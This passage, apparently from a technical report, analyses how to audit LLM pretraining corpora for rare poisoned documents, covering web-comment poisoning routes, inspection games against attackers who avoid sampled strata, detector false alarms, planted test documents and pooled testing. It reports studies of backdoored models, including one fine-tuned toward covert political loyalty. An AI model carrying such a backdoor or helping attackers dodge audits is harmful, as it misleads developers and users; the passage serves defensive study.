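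Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that text planted through one route, public comments on web pages, would end up in a training corpus. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%. They then simulated planting text, without posting anything on real websites. The text survived conversion from web page to plain text in 71.9% of cases. Of the pages that got that far, 5.5% passed the rule-based, language and quality filters used for Olmo 3's corpus. Multiplying the three figures gives an overall inclusion probability of about 0.13%.

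This inclusion probability is the chance that text aimed at a random page in the crawl ends up in the corpus, not the share of the corpus that is poisoned. It comes from a single set of filters and counts every page with comments as open to an attacker. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. If only such pages are open, the probability falls to about 0.03%.

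Stratifying by source name would barely narrow the search. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, while Common Crawl makes up 97%. In the reference case, Wikipedia would be 6.7 million documents. Inspecting all of them would take about 6% as much work as inspecting the 119-million-document sample, but would leave nearly all of the corpus unchecked.

Dividing Common Crawl itself into pages with and without comments is more useful. If pages with comments pass the filters about as often as other pages, they make up roughly 3.4% of the reference case's corpus, or 340 million documents. If all 250 poisons were among them, an auditor with a perfect detector would need to sample only 4 million of these pages for a 95% chance of finding one. The auditor would have to label them before they are converted to plain text, because the conversion discards much of a page's structure.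 Pages with automated adverts don't need their own stratum, because Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million advert slots in the crawl.

Sampling 4 million documents instead of 119 million is enough only if the poisons are in that stratum. If they entered the corpus by any other route, the smaller sample would contain none of them.

### An attacker who knows the weights

An attacker can hide poisoned documents in the part of a corpus that the auditor neglects, whereas factory defects don't move to avoid inspection. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) makes the same distinction between quality control and inspection games, which are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and an opponent who breaks the rules strategically. The field began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and environmental monitoring,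 according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

The simplest example in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) is ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If inspectors never check, passengers won't pay, and if they check everyone, everyone pays and the checks are wasted. No fixed choice is stable, so both sides have to randomise, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. The inspector should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. If the fare is 3 euros and the fine is 60, that means checking one passenger in 20, and a passenger then expects to pay 3 euros with or without a ticket.

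The same reasoning applies to a corpus with two sources. Suppose a developer buys a forum archive and a news archive but has time to inspect only one thoroughly. A thorough inspection always finds any poison in the archive. An attack that escapes inspection succeeds 60% of the time through the forum archive and 30% through the news archive.

If the auditor always inspects the forum because it is riskier, an attacker who knows this uses the news archive and succeeds 30% of the time. If the auditor tosses a coin, the attacker uses the forum and again succeeds 30% of the time. The best plan is to inspect the forum with a probability p that makes both routes equally attractive:

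0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.3 × p, so p = 2/3.

The attacker then succeeds 20% of the time through either source, even if they know p. The attacker's best plan is to use the forum one third of the time and the news archive two thirds, so the auditor catches an attack in the forum in two cases out of nine (1/3 × 2/3) and in the news archive equally often (2/3 × 1/3). An auditor who set the weights from past finds would therefore judge the sources equally risky and inspect them equally, which would raise the attacker's success rate back to 30%.

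A simple random sample is already a mixed strategy, because the auditor randomises over every possible set of documents. In the reference case, suppose the auditor uses half of the 119 million inspections on pages with comments. This covers 17.5% of those pages and is almost certain to detect poisons there, but it leaves only 0.62% coverage for the rest of the corpus. An attacker who knows this puts the poisons elsewhere, and the detection probability falls from 95% to 79%.

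Some weighting is still justified if one route works better for the attacker. Suppose an undetected attack through comments is four times as likely to succeed as an undetected attack by any other route, and each attack puts all 250 poisons in one stratum. The two routes are equally attractive when the sampling fraction is about ln(4)/250, or 0.55 percentage points, higher for pages with comments. The auditor should therefore inspect about 1.7% of the pages with comments and 1.2% of the rest. The difference is small because an attack goes undetected only if the sample misses all 250 poisons, so sampling a stratum slightly more heavily strongly deters attackers from using it. An auditor facing a well-informed attacker should stay close to a uniform sample.

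The auditor can publish these fractions but must keep the draw secret. In Munich, the actual checking rate was close to the formula's, yet fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to regular fare dodgers recognising the inspectors before the check began.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that an inspector can do better by announcing and committing to a mixed strategy in advance, because the opponent then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. This works only if the violator loses enough when caught. In a model of treaty verification, Avenhaus shows that a violator who gains d if undetected and loses b if caught will obey when the probability of missing a violation is below b/(b + d). A 5% miss probability deters anyone whose gain would be less than 19 times the loss. Someone who poisons web pages anonymously may lose only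 the effort it took, so even a 95% chance of detection may not deter them.

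## False alarms when almost every document is clean

The calculations so far cover poisoned documents that a detector misses, but a detector also raises false alarms by flagging clean ones. When only one document in 40 million is poisoned, even a very good detector flags far more clean documents than poisoned ones.

### The share of flags that are real

Let p be the prevalence, s the detector's sensitivity and q its false-positive rate. Of all the documents that the detector inspects, a share sp are poisons that it flags and a share q(1 − p) are clean documents that it flags. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a flagged document is a poison, known as the detector's precision:

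P(poison | flag) = sp / (sp + q(1 − p)).

The full scan of the toy corpus produced about 3 real flags and 20 false ones, a precision of about 13%. In the reference case, a detector that catches all 250 poisons and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 also flags a million clean documents in a full scan, so only about one flag in 4,000 is real. Sampling doesn't improve this ratio. A 1.19% sample holds about three poisons and produces about 11,900 false flags.

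The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged document is poisoned are the odds before the test, p/(1 − p), multiplied by s/q. Since the odds start at 1 to 40 million in the reference case, a perfectly sensitive detector would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 40 million for half its flags to be correct.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows the effect at much higher prevalence. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, rate 100 random transcripts from each training set for how concerning they were. When poisons made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven top-rated transcripts were real poisons. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. The counts are tiny, but the odds of 5 to 2, 3 to 2 and 1 to 2 are close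 to what Bayes' rule predicts, which is that the odds roughly halve when prevalence halves. Two false flags per hundred transcripts would mean about 200 million false flags in the reference case.

### How long the review takes

If each flag takes two minutes to review, one person working full-time would need about 33,000 hours, or 17 years, to review a million false flags. The 11,900 false flags from the sample would take about 400 hours, or ten weeks.

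| False-positive rate | False flags in a full scan | Review hours | False flags in a 1.19% sample | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 million | 3.3 million | 1.19 million | 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 330,000 | 119,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 33,000 | 11,900 | 400 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 330 | 119 | 4 |
| 1 in 40 million | 250 | 8 | 3 | 0.1 |

Even 400 hours is a small fraction of the 38 years that a person would need to read the whole sample.

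An auditor who needs to find only one poisoned document doesn't have to review every flag from a full scan. If the auditor reviews the flags in random order, the first poisoned document will appear after about 4,000 flags on average, and within 11,900 in 95% of cases. The 95% figure is the same for the sample, so reviewing all million flags makes sense only if the auditor wants to identify the poisoned documents.

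Counting the flags can't replace reviewing them. If false flags occur independently, their number in a full scan varies by about 1,000 either way by chance (the square root of a million), so an extra 250 would go unnoticed.

### A second detector for the flagged documents

An auditor can run a second, more careful detector on the documents the first one flags. Suppose the first has 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. A full scan flags 225 poisoned documents and a million clean ones. If the second detector also has 90% sensitivity, a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and errors independent of the first's, about 203 poisoned and 1,000 clean documents remain. One in six of these is poisoned, and reviewing them all takes 40 hours. The second detector can use far more compute per document because it runs on only 0.01% of the corpus.

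The two stages together have 81% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10 million. For a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document, the auditor needs to sample 147 million documents instead of 119 million. However, a human reviewer has to check only about 18 flagged documents, three of which are poisoned.

These figures hold only if the second detector is as accurate on the first one's false alarms as it is on other clean documents. Web text includes server logs, keyword spam and pages garbled by encoding errors, some of which look much like the gibberish poisons in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A perplexity filter flags such a document because its tokens are hard to predict. A language model prompted to check whether the document turns into gibberish will also flag it, because the document does contain gibberish, even though nobody planted it.

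Even a small overlap of this kind can greatly increase the number of false flags. If 1% of the first stage's million false flags are documents that the second stage always flags too, about 11,000 false flags remain instead of 1,000, and reviewing them takes about 370 hours.

Detectors of AI-written text give some evidence on how often such overlaps occur. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two of them on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, so almost every flag had to be false. One was a trained classifier, and the other, Binoculars, judges text by how predictable it is to a pair of language models. Both flagged the same 5,278 pages, against 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. They also ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pre-2022 pages. It flagged two, or 1 in 10,000, and neither was among the 1,593 that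 the classifier had flagged. By the rule of three, Pangram's false-positive rate on pages the classifier flags is probably below 1 in 530. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the rate of 1 in 1,000 assumed above.

Detectors that rely on the same signal can raise false alarms on the same documents. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text, each set to flag 1% of human-written documents. When the human texts contained invisible characters, three detectors that measure a text's predictability flagged 62%, 81% and 98% of them, while two trained classifiers flagged almost none. An auditor should therefore choose a second stage that relies on a different signal from the first.

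Shared misses matter less here than when an auditor runs two detectors side by side, because a poison that the first stage misses is lost anyway. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the labelled AI-written texts that the classifier from the same developer had missed, but only 4% of those that the classifier had caught. Neither stage helps if the poison has no visible sign. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that fluent false passages written by a language model get past both perplexity filters and duplicate checks.

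### How well real detectors perform

Research on finding poisoned training examples began largely with image classifiers. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) reports that most early methods trained a model on the suspect data and looked for a separate cluster of poisons in its internal representations. The separation was often weak when poisons were rare. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng et al., 2023) compared such methods across 56 attack settings and found that they did poorly when poisons made up as little as 0.05% of the data, which is still 20,000 times the prevalence in the reference case.

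A later test on image-caption pairs came closer. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained a model on 2.3 million pairs, of which 0.01%, or about 230, were poisons. That is nearly the same number as in the reference case, but a share of the data 4,000 times as large. For each pair, the researchers measured the distance to its nearest neighbours in the model's representation and compared it with those neighbours' distances to their own nearest neighbours. Poisons stood out because, in a random batch of 2,048 pairs, nearly all their neighbours were clean and far away.

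At 95% sensitivity, the method's false-positive rate was 0.25%, and one flag in 27 would be real in that dataset. At the same rates, a full scan in the reference case would produce 25 million false flags, and one flag in about 105,000 would be real. The false-positive rate depended heavily on the attack and the model. It rose to 11% for poisons whose captions already matched the image, and to 23% for the original attack with a different type of image model, even though poisons were then ten times as common.

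*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on question-and-answer data for fine-tuning. The detector calculates how each example would change the model's output layer and measures how widely that change spreads across directions. In the experiments, the changes from poisoned examples spread more widely than those from clean ones. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, the detector caught all of them in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four attacks. The reported scores imply false-positive rates from about 0.02% to 10%, depending mostly on the dataset.

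Sensitivity stayed at 100% when the share of poisons fell to 1%. However, the method normally sets its threshold in the dip between two peaks, one for clean examples and one for poisons. In the reference case, 250 poisons among 10 billion documents would form no visible peak, so the method would have to use its fixed fallback threshold. The team lists pretraining data as a question for further research.

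Perplexity filters can do worse than chance. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one on equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. With a false-positive rate of up to 5%, the filter found 2.8% of the poisons in one dataset and none of those with a trigger based on meaning, whereas flagging 5% of examples at random would find about 5% of the poisons.

The table applies each test's false-positive rate to a full scan of the reference case. The sensitivity for Claude Haiku 4.5 is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the nine poisons it rated highly by the roughly 22 that the three samples should have contained.

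| Detector and test | Share of poisons in the test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | False flags in the reference case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distances, image-caption pairs (Huang and colleagues) | 0.01% | 95% | 0.25% | 25 million |
| Spread of gradients, fine-tuning data (Zhao and colleagues) | 10% | 100% | 0.02% to 10% | 2 million to 1 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, fine-tuning transcripts (Lamerton and Roger) | 3% to 12.5% | about 40% | about 2% | 200 million |
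| Perplexity filter, fine-tuning data (*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*) | 50% | 0% to 2.8% | up to 5% | up to 500 million |

None of these detectors reaches the false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 assumed earlier, although the best result from Zhao and colleagues comes within a factor of about two. Better prompts may not bring language models to that rate either. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), Claude Haiku inspected a 1% sample of training transcripts, and even with the best prompt the researchers found, only one of its 22 flags was correct.

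The quality filters that developers already use are no substitute. Zhang and colleagues ran three published sets of poisoned examples and their clean originals through such filters. The survival rates of the two versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

### Deleting flagged documents without reading them

A developer who only wants to weaken a possible attack can skip the review and delete everything the detector flags. Deleting a million clean documents by mistake would remove only 0.01% of the reference corpus. A detector with 90% sensitivity would miss about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, well below the 100 at which the gibberish backdoor failed.

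Huang and colleagues tested a more drastic version, in which they removed the 10% of image-caption pairs with the highest outlier scores and retrained the model. Before removal, nine attacks had success rates of 67% to 100%. Afterwards, seven had rates below 1% and the other two had rates of 10% and 15%. The model's accuracy on clean images changed by no more than one percentage point.

However, a developer who deletes flagged documents without reading them won't learn whether anyone attacked the corpus, or which source to investigate. The deletions can also remove far more of some kinds of text than others. In the pre-2022 pages that Visokay and colleagues examined, deleting every page their main classifier flagged would have removed 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones.

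### Testing a detector with planted documents

The false-positive rate is easy to estimate because nearly every document is clean. If a detector flags 100 documents in a random sample of a million, its false-positive rate is about 1 in 10,000. The sample should come from the corpus itself, because the rate can be very different on other data. Visokay and colleagues set their classifier's threshold to flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts, but then found far higher rates on web pages. The false flags clustered on particular sites, probably because page templates triggered the classifier. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) corrects a similar mistake. The original false-positive rate was measured on sessions that contained blocked attacks, and the detector flagged 41.2% of sessions in ordinary harmless use.

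Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because the auditor has no known poisons to count. One solution is to write harmless test pages that resemble a known kind of poison, such as the cooking pages that switch to verse after "velvet barometer", and mix them into a copy of the documents due for inspection. The auditor then runs the audit as usual and counts how many of the planted pages it flags. If it flags 270 out of 300, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 93%. If it flags all 300, the sensitivity is above 99% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

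Reviewers who have to dismiss thousands of harmless flags for each real one may start dismissing the real ones too. Planted poisoned documents would reveal this, but the reviewers shouldn't know about them. In an audit that inspects 1.19% of the corpus, these test documents should go directly into the sample, because if 300 were added to the corpus instead, only three or four would be sampled.

The number of planted documents can affect how well a detector works. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested detectors on passages that a language model looks up before answering. With one poisoned passage, two outlier scores ranked attacked cases above clean ones 99.9% of the time. With five, the figure fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Other detectors depend on the trained model having learned the backdoor, so they can fail when there are too few poisoned documents. *ConfGuard* (2025)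 reports lower sensitivity at low poisoning rates and suggests this as the reason.

The main limitation of planted documents is that they measure sensitivity only to the kinds of poison the auditor thought of. Suppose the auditor plants 30 documents of each of ten kinds, and the detector flags every document of nine kinds and none of the tenth. Its average sensitivity is 90%, but a full scan would miss all the poison if an attacker used the tenth kind. Planting more documents of the same ten kinds would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't measure sensitivity to an eleventh. The auditor should therefore report sensitivity separately for each kind.

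In the study by Visokay and colleagues, the main classifier caught between 66% and 100% of the texts involving AI, depending on the collection of labelled texts, and Binoculars caught between 36% and 73%. Including texts from the collection used to train the main classifier would have raised its estimated sensitivity to fully AI-written English from 73% to 90%. For the same reason, the people who build a poison detector shouldn't be the only ones who write its test documents.

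### What counts as proof

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and how far their confirmations can be trusted depends on how well the earlier stages have narrowed the search. Suppose a reviewer confirms 99% of the poisoned documents they see and wrongly confirms 1% of the clean ones. After the single-stage scan with 90% sensitivity, the reviewer would confirm about 223 poisoned documents and 10,000 clean ones, so only 2% of those confirmed would be poisoned. After the two-stage screen, the reviewer would confirm 201 poisoned documents and 10 clean ones, so 95% would be poisoned.

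Reviewers with clear criteria can agree on which documents are defective. Zhang and colleagues had three people check 322 documents from Poison Fountain, the service that supplies AI crawlers with text and code containing deliberate errors. The reviewers' agreement on whether a document was defective was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Six language models given the same instructions scored only 0.16 to 0.57 against the human labels. But the reviewers found defects in just 68% of the documents, so a document from a service built for poisoning can still look sound.

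A document's origin provides separate evidence. When Zhang and colleagues found a page from a crawler trap in the FineWeb dataset, its timestamp matched, to the second, Common Crawl's record of the visit. Such records are especially useful for identifying text from Poison Fountain, which writes new text for each request, so there is no fixed text to search for. They can prove where a document came from, but not that it would change a model's behaviour.

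The reviewer can test for a backdoor by trying a suspected trigger from a flagged document on a model trained on the corpus. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test after finding 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, in a public dataset. They used optimisation to recover a trigger pattern for that caption. When they added the pattern to unrelated test images, their own model matched 92% of the images to the cake caption. A public model trained on a larger dataset matched 99% to the caption when they used a pattern recovered from that model.

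As a control, they ran the procedure twice for a great white shark, and the resulting patterns worked only 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because the cake search started from a cake picture, while the shark searches started from random values. The comparison is still much stronger evidence than the pictures' odd appearance.

A trigger that works may also have nothing to do with the corpus. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that a string with a high success rate may be a generic jailbreak, which gets a model to drop its safety rules without any planted backdoor. Trying the string on a model trained on different data would help rule this out. A reviewer who has a prompt that sets off the behaviour can also trace the output to the training examples responsible. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) did this with nearly 100% precision in a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples,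 5% of them poisoned.

Even a confirmed backdoor may be accidental. Huang and colleagues believe that the birthday cake backdoor arose by accident from too many copies of similar pictures with the same caption. A developer would want to remove the pictures either way, but would need evidence about who published them, and why, before treating the source as hostile.

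## Pooled testing and the limit set by pool size

The audits described so far test documents one at a time, so nearly all the tests are spent on clean documents. US Army doctors had the same problem in the 1940s when they screened recruits for syphilis. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) traces the solution to a 1943 paper by Robert Dorfman, who proposed pooling blood from many recruits and testing the mixture once. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and a positive result means at least one of them is infected.

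Suppose at first that the test is perfect, meaning it is positive whenever a pool of documents from the corpus contains at least one poisoned document and negative otherwise.

### Dorfman's two rounds

The auditor divides n documents into g equal pools and tests each pool once. In the second round, the auditor tests every document in the positive pools individually. If there are k poisons, at most k pools are positive and each holds n/g documents, so the total number of tests is at most

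g + kn/g.

More pools mean more tests in the first round and fewer in the second. The worst-case total is smallest when both rounds use the same number of tests, which happens at g = √(nk) pools of √(n/k) documents each and takes at most 2√(nk) tests.

The toy corpus of 1,000 documents and 4 poisons is split into 63 pools of about 16 documents. The first round takes 63 tests and the second at most 64, for a total of at most 127 instead of 1,000. In the reference case, the auditor makes 1.58 million pools of 6,325 documents each. Both rounds together take at most 3.2 million tests instead of 10 billion, but each pool contains 6.3 million tokens of text.

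### Halving a positive pool

Testing the documents in a positive pool one by one is wasteful because most of them are clean. Binary splitting, which Aldridge and colleagues credit to Milton Sobel and Phyllis Groll, repeatedly halves the pool. The auditor tests one half and continues the search there if it is positive. If it is negative, the other half must contain the poison, so the search continues in that half. Four tests narrow a pool of 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1 document. A fifth test, on the other 15 documents, checks for a second poisoned document.

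This method works best when the first pools contain about one poison on average. In the reference case, the auditor would start with 250 pools of 40 million documents each. Each poison then takes up to 26 halvings and one check of the remaining documents, so the whole search needs at most 7,000 tests.

### Choosing all the pools in advance

Dorfman's scheme and binary splitting are adaptive, meaning that earlier results determine later pools. A nonadaptive design fixes every pool beforehand, so the auditor can run all the tests at once. Each document goes into several overlapping pools. After the tests, in a step called decoding, the auditor works out which documents could have produced the results.

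An example from Aldridge and colleagues has seven items, here documents, and five tests.

| Test | Documents in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 6 | negative |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 7 | positive |
| C | 1, 5 | negative |
| D | 2, 3, 5, 6 | positive |
| E | 1, 3, 4, 6 | positive |

Tests A and C clear documents 1, 3, 5 and 6, leaving 2, 4 and 7 as suspects. Test D was positive, and document 2 is the only suspect in its pool, so document 2 must be poisoned. Test E proves the same about document 4. Document 7 appears only in test B, whose positive result documents 2 and 4 already explain, so it could be clean or poisoned. Since poisoned documents are rare, the usual rule is to presume it clean.

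In large corpora, each document should go into about the same number of randomly chosen pools. For the reference case, Aldridge and colleagues' formula for this decoding rule gives about 9,100 tests, with each document in about 25 of them. The formula is exact only in the limit of very large corpora, so a real design would need somewhat more tests.

### The fewest tests that could work

No scheme can do much better than these. An auditor who knows that exactly two of seven documents are poisoned has to distinguish between 21 possible pairs. Four yes-or-no tests have only 16 possible patterns of results, so at least two pairs would share a pattern and the auditor couldn't tell them apart. Five tests have 32 patterns, which may be enough.

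The same argument for k poisons among n documents gives the counting bound:

number of tests ≥ log₂ C(n, k).

In the reference case, the bound is about 6,670 tests, and it applies to both adaptive and nonadaptive schemes. Each test below the bound halves the best possible chance of identifying all 250 poisoned documents, so with ten fewer tests that chance is below 1 in 800.

Binary splitting comes within about 5% of the bound. Searching 10 billion documents with only 7,000 tests requires a test that can detect one poisoned document among 40 million.

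### When a pool can hold only so many documents

A yes-or-no test is most informative when both answers are equally likely. In *Nearly Optimal Sparse Group Testing*, Gandikota, Grigorescu and colleagues (2018) calculate that this requires pools of about (n/k) ln 2 items, or 28 million documents in the reference case. Laboratories use far smaller pools. In *Near-Optimal Sparsity-Constrained Group Testing*, Gebhard, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2020) cite a limit of about 80 samples for HIV tests and limits of 5 and 64 for two COVID-19 tests. A text detector can also examine only a limited amount at once.

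If a pool can hold at most ρ documents, the auditor needs at least n/ρ tests to include every document once. With pools of 100, that is 100 million tests, about 15,000 times the counting bound. Gebhard and colleagues proved that even adaptive schemes can't reliably identify every defective item with fewer than about n/ρ tests.

Small pools are inefficient because their results are so predictable. A pool of 100 documents contains a poison about once in 400,000 tests, so each test yields about 0.00005 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a test that is positive half the time. Gandikota and colleagues used this reasoning to derive a lower bound on the number of tests in nonadaptive designs. Identifying all 250 poisons takes 6,670 bits, so a nonadaptive design with pools of 100 would need at least 133 million tests.

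Fixed designs actually require even more tests. For pools of a constant size and defects this rare, Gebhard and colleagues put the requirement at about 2n/(ρ + 1) tests, or 198 million in the reference case. A simple grid nearly achieves this. Gandikota and colleagues illustrate the idea with nine items in a 3 × 3 square. Testing each row and column takes six tests, and a single defective item lies where the positive row and column cross. With pools of 100, the auditor can arrange the corpus in a million squares of 100 × 100 documents and test every row and column, which takes 200 million tests. There is about a 97% chance that no two of the 250 poisoned documents share a square, in which case the crossings identify them all.

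An adaptive auditor needs half as many tests, because the second round concentrates on the few positive pools. The table shows how the tests are divided between the rounds, assuming that every poisoned document is in a different pool, which makes the second round as long as possible.

| Documents per pool | Tokens per pool | First-round tests | Second round, one by one | Second round, by halving |
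|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 100 million | 25,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 250,000 | 2,750 |
| 6,325 | 6.3 million | 1.58 million | 1.58 million | 3,500 |
| 40 million | 40 billion | 250 | 10 billion | 6,750 |

With pools of 100 or 1,000, nearly all the tests are in the first round, so a more efficient second round would barely reduce the total number of tests. Only a larger pool would reduce it much.

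### Reading a pool costs as much as reading its documents

The number of tests is a good measure of cost in blood screening, because a laboratory pays about the same to test a mixture of 50 samples as to test one. But a text detector has to process every token in the pool, so a first round that covers the corpus reads all 10 trillion tokens, as a full scan does, and every later test adds to that total.

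The schemes that need the fewest tests can require the most reading:

| Scheme | Tests | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan, one document at a time | 10 billion | 10 trillion |
| Grid with pools of 100 | 200 million | 20 trillion |
| Dorfman's scheme | 3.2 million | just over 10 trillion |
| Nonadaptive design with random pools | 9,100 | about 250 trillion |
| Binary splitting from 250 pools | 7,000 | up to 30 trillion |

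Dorfman's scheme reads the least text of the pooled methods because its second round rereads only 0.016% of the corpus, but it still reads slightly more than a full scan. The random design puts each document in about 25 pools, so the detector reads the corpus about 25 times. An auditor can copy a document without limit, whereas a blood sample eventually runs out, but each copy takes as much computation to read as the original.

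### When pooling still saves

Let c(x) be the cost of testing a pool of x documents. A full scan costs n × c(1). Dorfman's scheme costs (n/x) × c(x) for the first round and at most kx × c(1) for the second. Even with the longest possible second round, it is therefore cheaper than the full scan when

c(x)/x < c(1) × (1 − kx/n).

For pools of 100 in the reference case, the last factor is 0.9999975, so the second round hardly matters. Pooling saves work if the work per test grows more slowly than the pool size, because each document then takes less work to test in a pool than alone. If the work grows in proportion to pool size, pooling takes slightly more work than testing documents individually, and if it grows faster, the difference is larger.

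*Single and multi-objective optimal designs for group testing experiments* (Yeh, Wong and Zhou, 2025) uses a cost model in which a pool of x people costs a + bx, where a is the price of the laboratory test and b is the price of enrolling one person. The cost per person is b + a/x. Larger pools shrink a/x towards zero but leave b unchanged, so pooling can cut the cost per person by a factor of at most (a + b)/b. For a blood test, a may be much larger than b, so the saving can be very large.

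For text, b is the work of reading one document, and a is the fixed overhead of each test. Suppose the detector is a language model that has to read 1,000 tokens of instructions before each test, and each document is 1,000 tokens long. The detector reads 2,000 tokens to test a document alone, but only 1,010 tokens per document in a pool of 100. This nearly halves the number of tokens read, and no pool can do more than halve it. If the instructions are only 100 tokens long, pooling can save at most about 9%. In both cases, a pool of 10 achieves 90% of the maximum saving.

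A larger saving requires a test that doesn't process each document in full. A neural network that merges several documents into one input might qualify, if the merging takes little compute and preserves the signs of poison.

### Dilution and other errors

Pooling can cause test errors. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* (2021) explains that a pool made up mostly of negative samples may test negative even though it contains a positive one. *Group Testing Enables Asymptomatic Screening for COVID-19 Mitigation* (2020) stresses that the rate of such misses depends on pool size, because more negative samples dilute the virus. A detector that reads many documents together could fail in a similar way if one odd passage stands out less among a hundred ordinary ones.

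Mathematicians describe these errors with several models, which have different consequences for the number of tests:

| Model | What goes wrong | Effect on the number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | Any result flips with a fixed probability r | At least 1/(1 − h(r)) times as many |
| Addition noise | A clean pool tests positive with probability r | Grows roughly as 1/(1 − r) |
| Dilution noise | Each poison in a pool independently fails to register with probability r | Grows as 1/(1 − r)² or 1/(1 − r), depending on the design |

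In the first row, h(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) is the uncertainty, in bits, that the flips introduce. If 11% of results flip, h(r) is almost exactly one half, so each test yields at most about half a bit. The counting bound for the reference case doubles to about 13,300 tests, and Aldridge and colleagues show that this limit also applies to adaptive schemes.

Under dilution noise, a pool with one poison tests negative with probability r, and a pool with three does so with probability r³. *Group Testing in the High Dilution Regime* (Arpino, Grometto and Bandeira, 2021) therefore makes pools larger than the size that suits perfect tests by a factor of 1/(1 − r), so that as many poisons register in each pool as would without noise. The required number of tests then grows as 1/(1 − r), compared with 1/(1 − r)² in earlier designs, which kept the smaller pools. If 90% of poisons fail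 to register, noise multiplies the number of tests by about 10 instead of 100.

Enlarging the pools works only if r stays the same. If larger pools make the detector miss more, as happens with virus samples, enlarging them can make the problem worse. It also can't help an auditor whose pools are already as large as the detector can handle.

For pools of limited size, Gandikota and colleagues prove that a fixed design can tolerate symmetric noise if the number of tests is multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the corpus size. In the reference case, with pools of 100 and 5% of results flipped, their guarantee requires about 23 billion tests, more than one per document. They suspect that a sharper proof could remove the logarithmic factor.

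Dilution is especially harmful in Dorfman's scheme, because a false negative in the first round clears the whole pool with no further testing. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisons tested alone but only 60% of pools that contain one. A full scan would find 225 of the 250 poisons. If errors in the two rounds are independent, the pooled audit would find 250 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 135. Running the first round three times, reshuffling the pools each time, would raise the share of poisons that reach the second round to 94%, but the detector would have to read the corpus three times. Reshuffling also doesn't help with a poison that the detector misses regardless of which documents share its pool.

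False alarms are a smaller problem for the amount of reading. Yeh and colleagues give a formula for the share of pools that test positive. With sensitivity s, false-positive rate q and prevalence p, it is

s − (s − q)(1 − p)^x.

For pools of 100 documents with s = 90% and q = 1%, about a million of the 100 million pools test positive, and only about 225 of those contain poison. Retesting every document in the positive pools means rereading 1% of the corpus.

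But pooling doesn't make false alarms rarer if individual documents cause them. If each clean document has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the detector, a pool of 100 clean documents has about a 1% chance of triggering it. The second round then flags the same million clean documents that a full scan would have flagged.

An auditor can measure dilution before choosing a pool size. *A comparison of group testing architectures for COVID-19 testing* (2020) advises laboratories to monitor how many extra false negatives pooling causes, and to shrink the pools until that number is acceptable. For a corpus, the auditor could put the same harmless test documents in pools of 1, 10 and 100 and compare how often the detector flags the pools of each size.

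### Learning that poison exists

Identifying all 250 poisons takes thousands of tests because there are so many possible sets of 250 documents. One perfect test of the entire corpus would show whether it contains any poison. If it did, the auditor could find one of the poisons with 34 more tests, each halving the set of documents left to search.

A few more tests would show roughly how many poisons there are, which matters if an attack fails below a certain number. Aldridge and colleagues describe a method that uses random pools. In the reference case, the auditor could use pools of about 28 million documents, so that half the tests would be positive if the corpus contained 250 poisons. With 100 poisons, only 24% would be positive, and with 1,000 poisons, 94% would be. A few dozen tests could usually tell these cases apart.

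Pooled testing for rare poisoned documents requires a test that responds to a single one in an enormous pool. Training a model on the corpus and checking it for a backdoor also tests the whole corpus, but gives a positive result only if there are enough poisoned documents to plant the backdoor.

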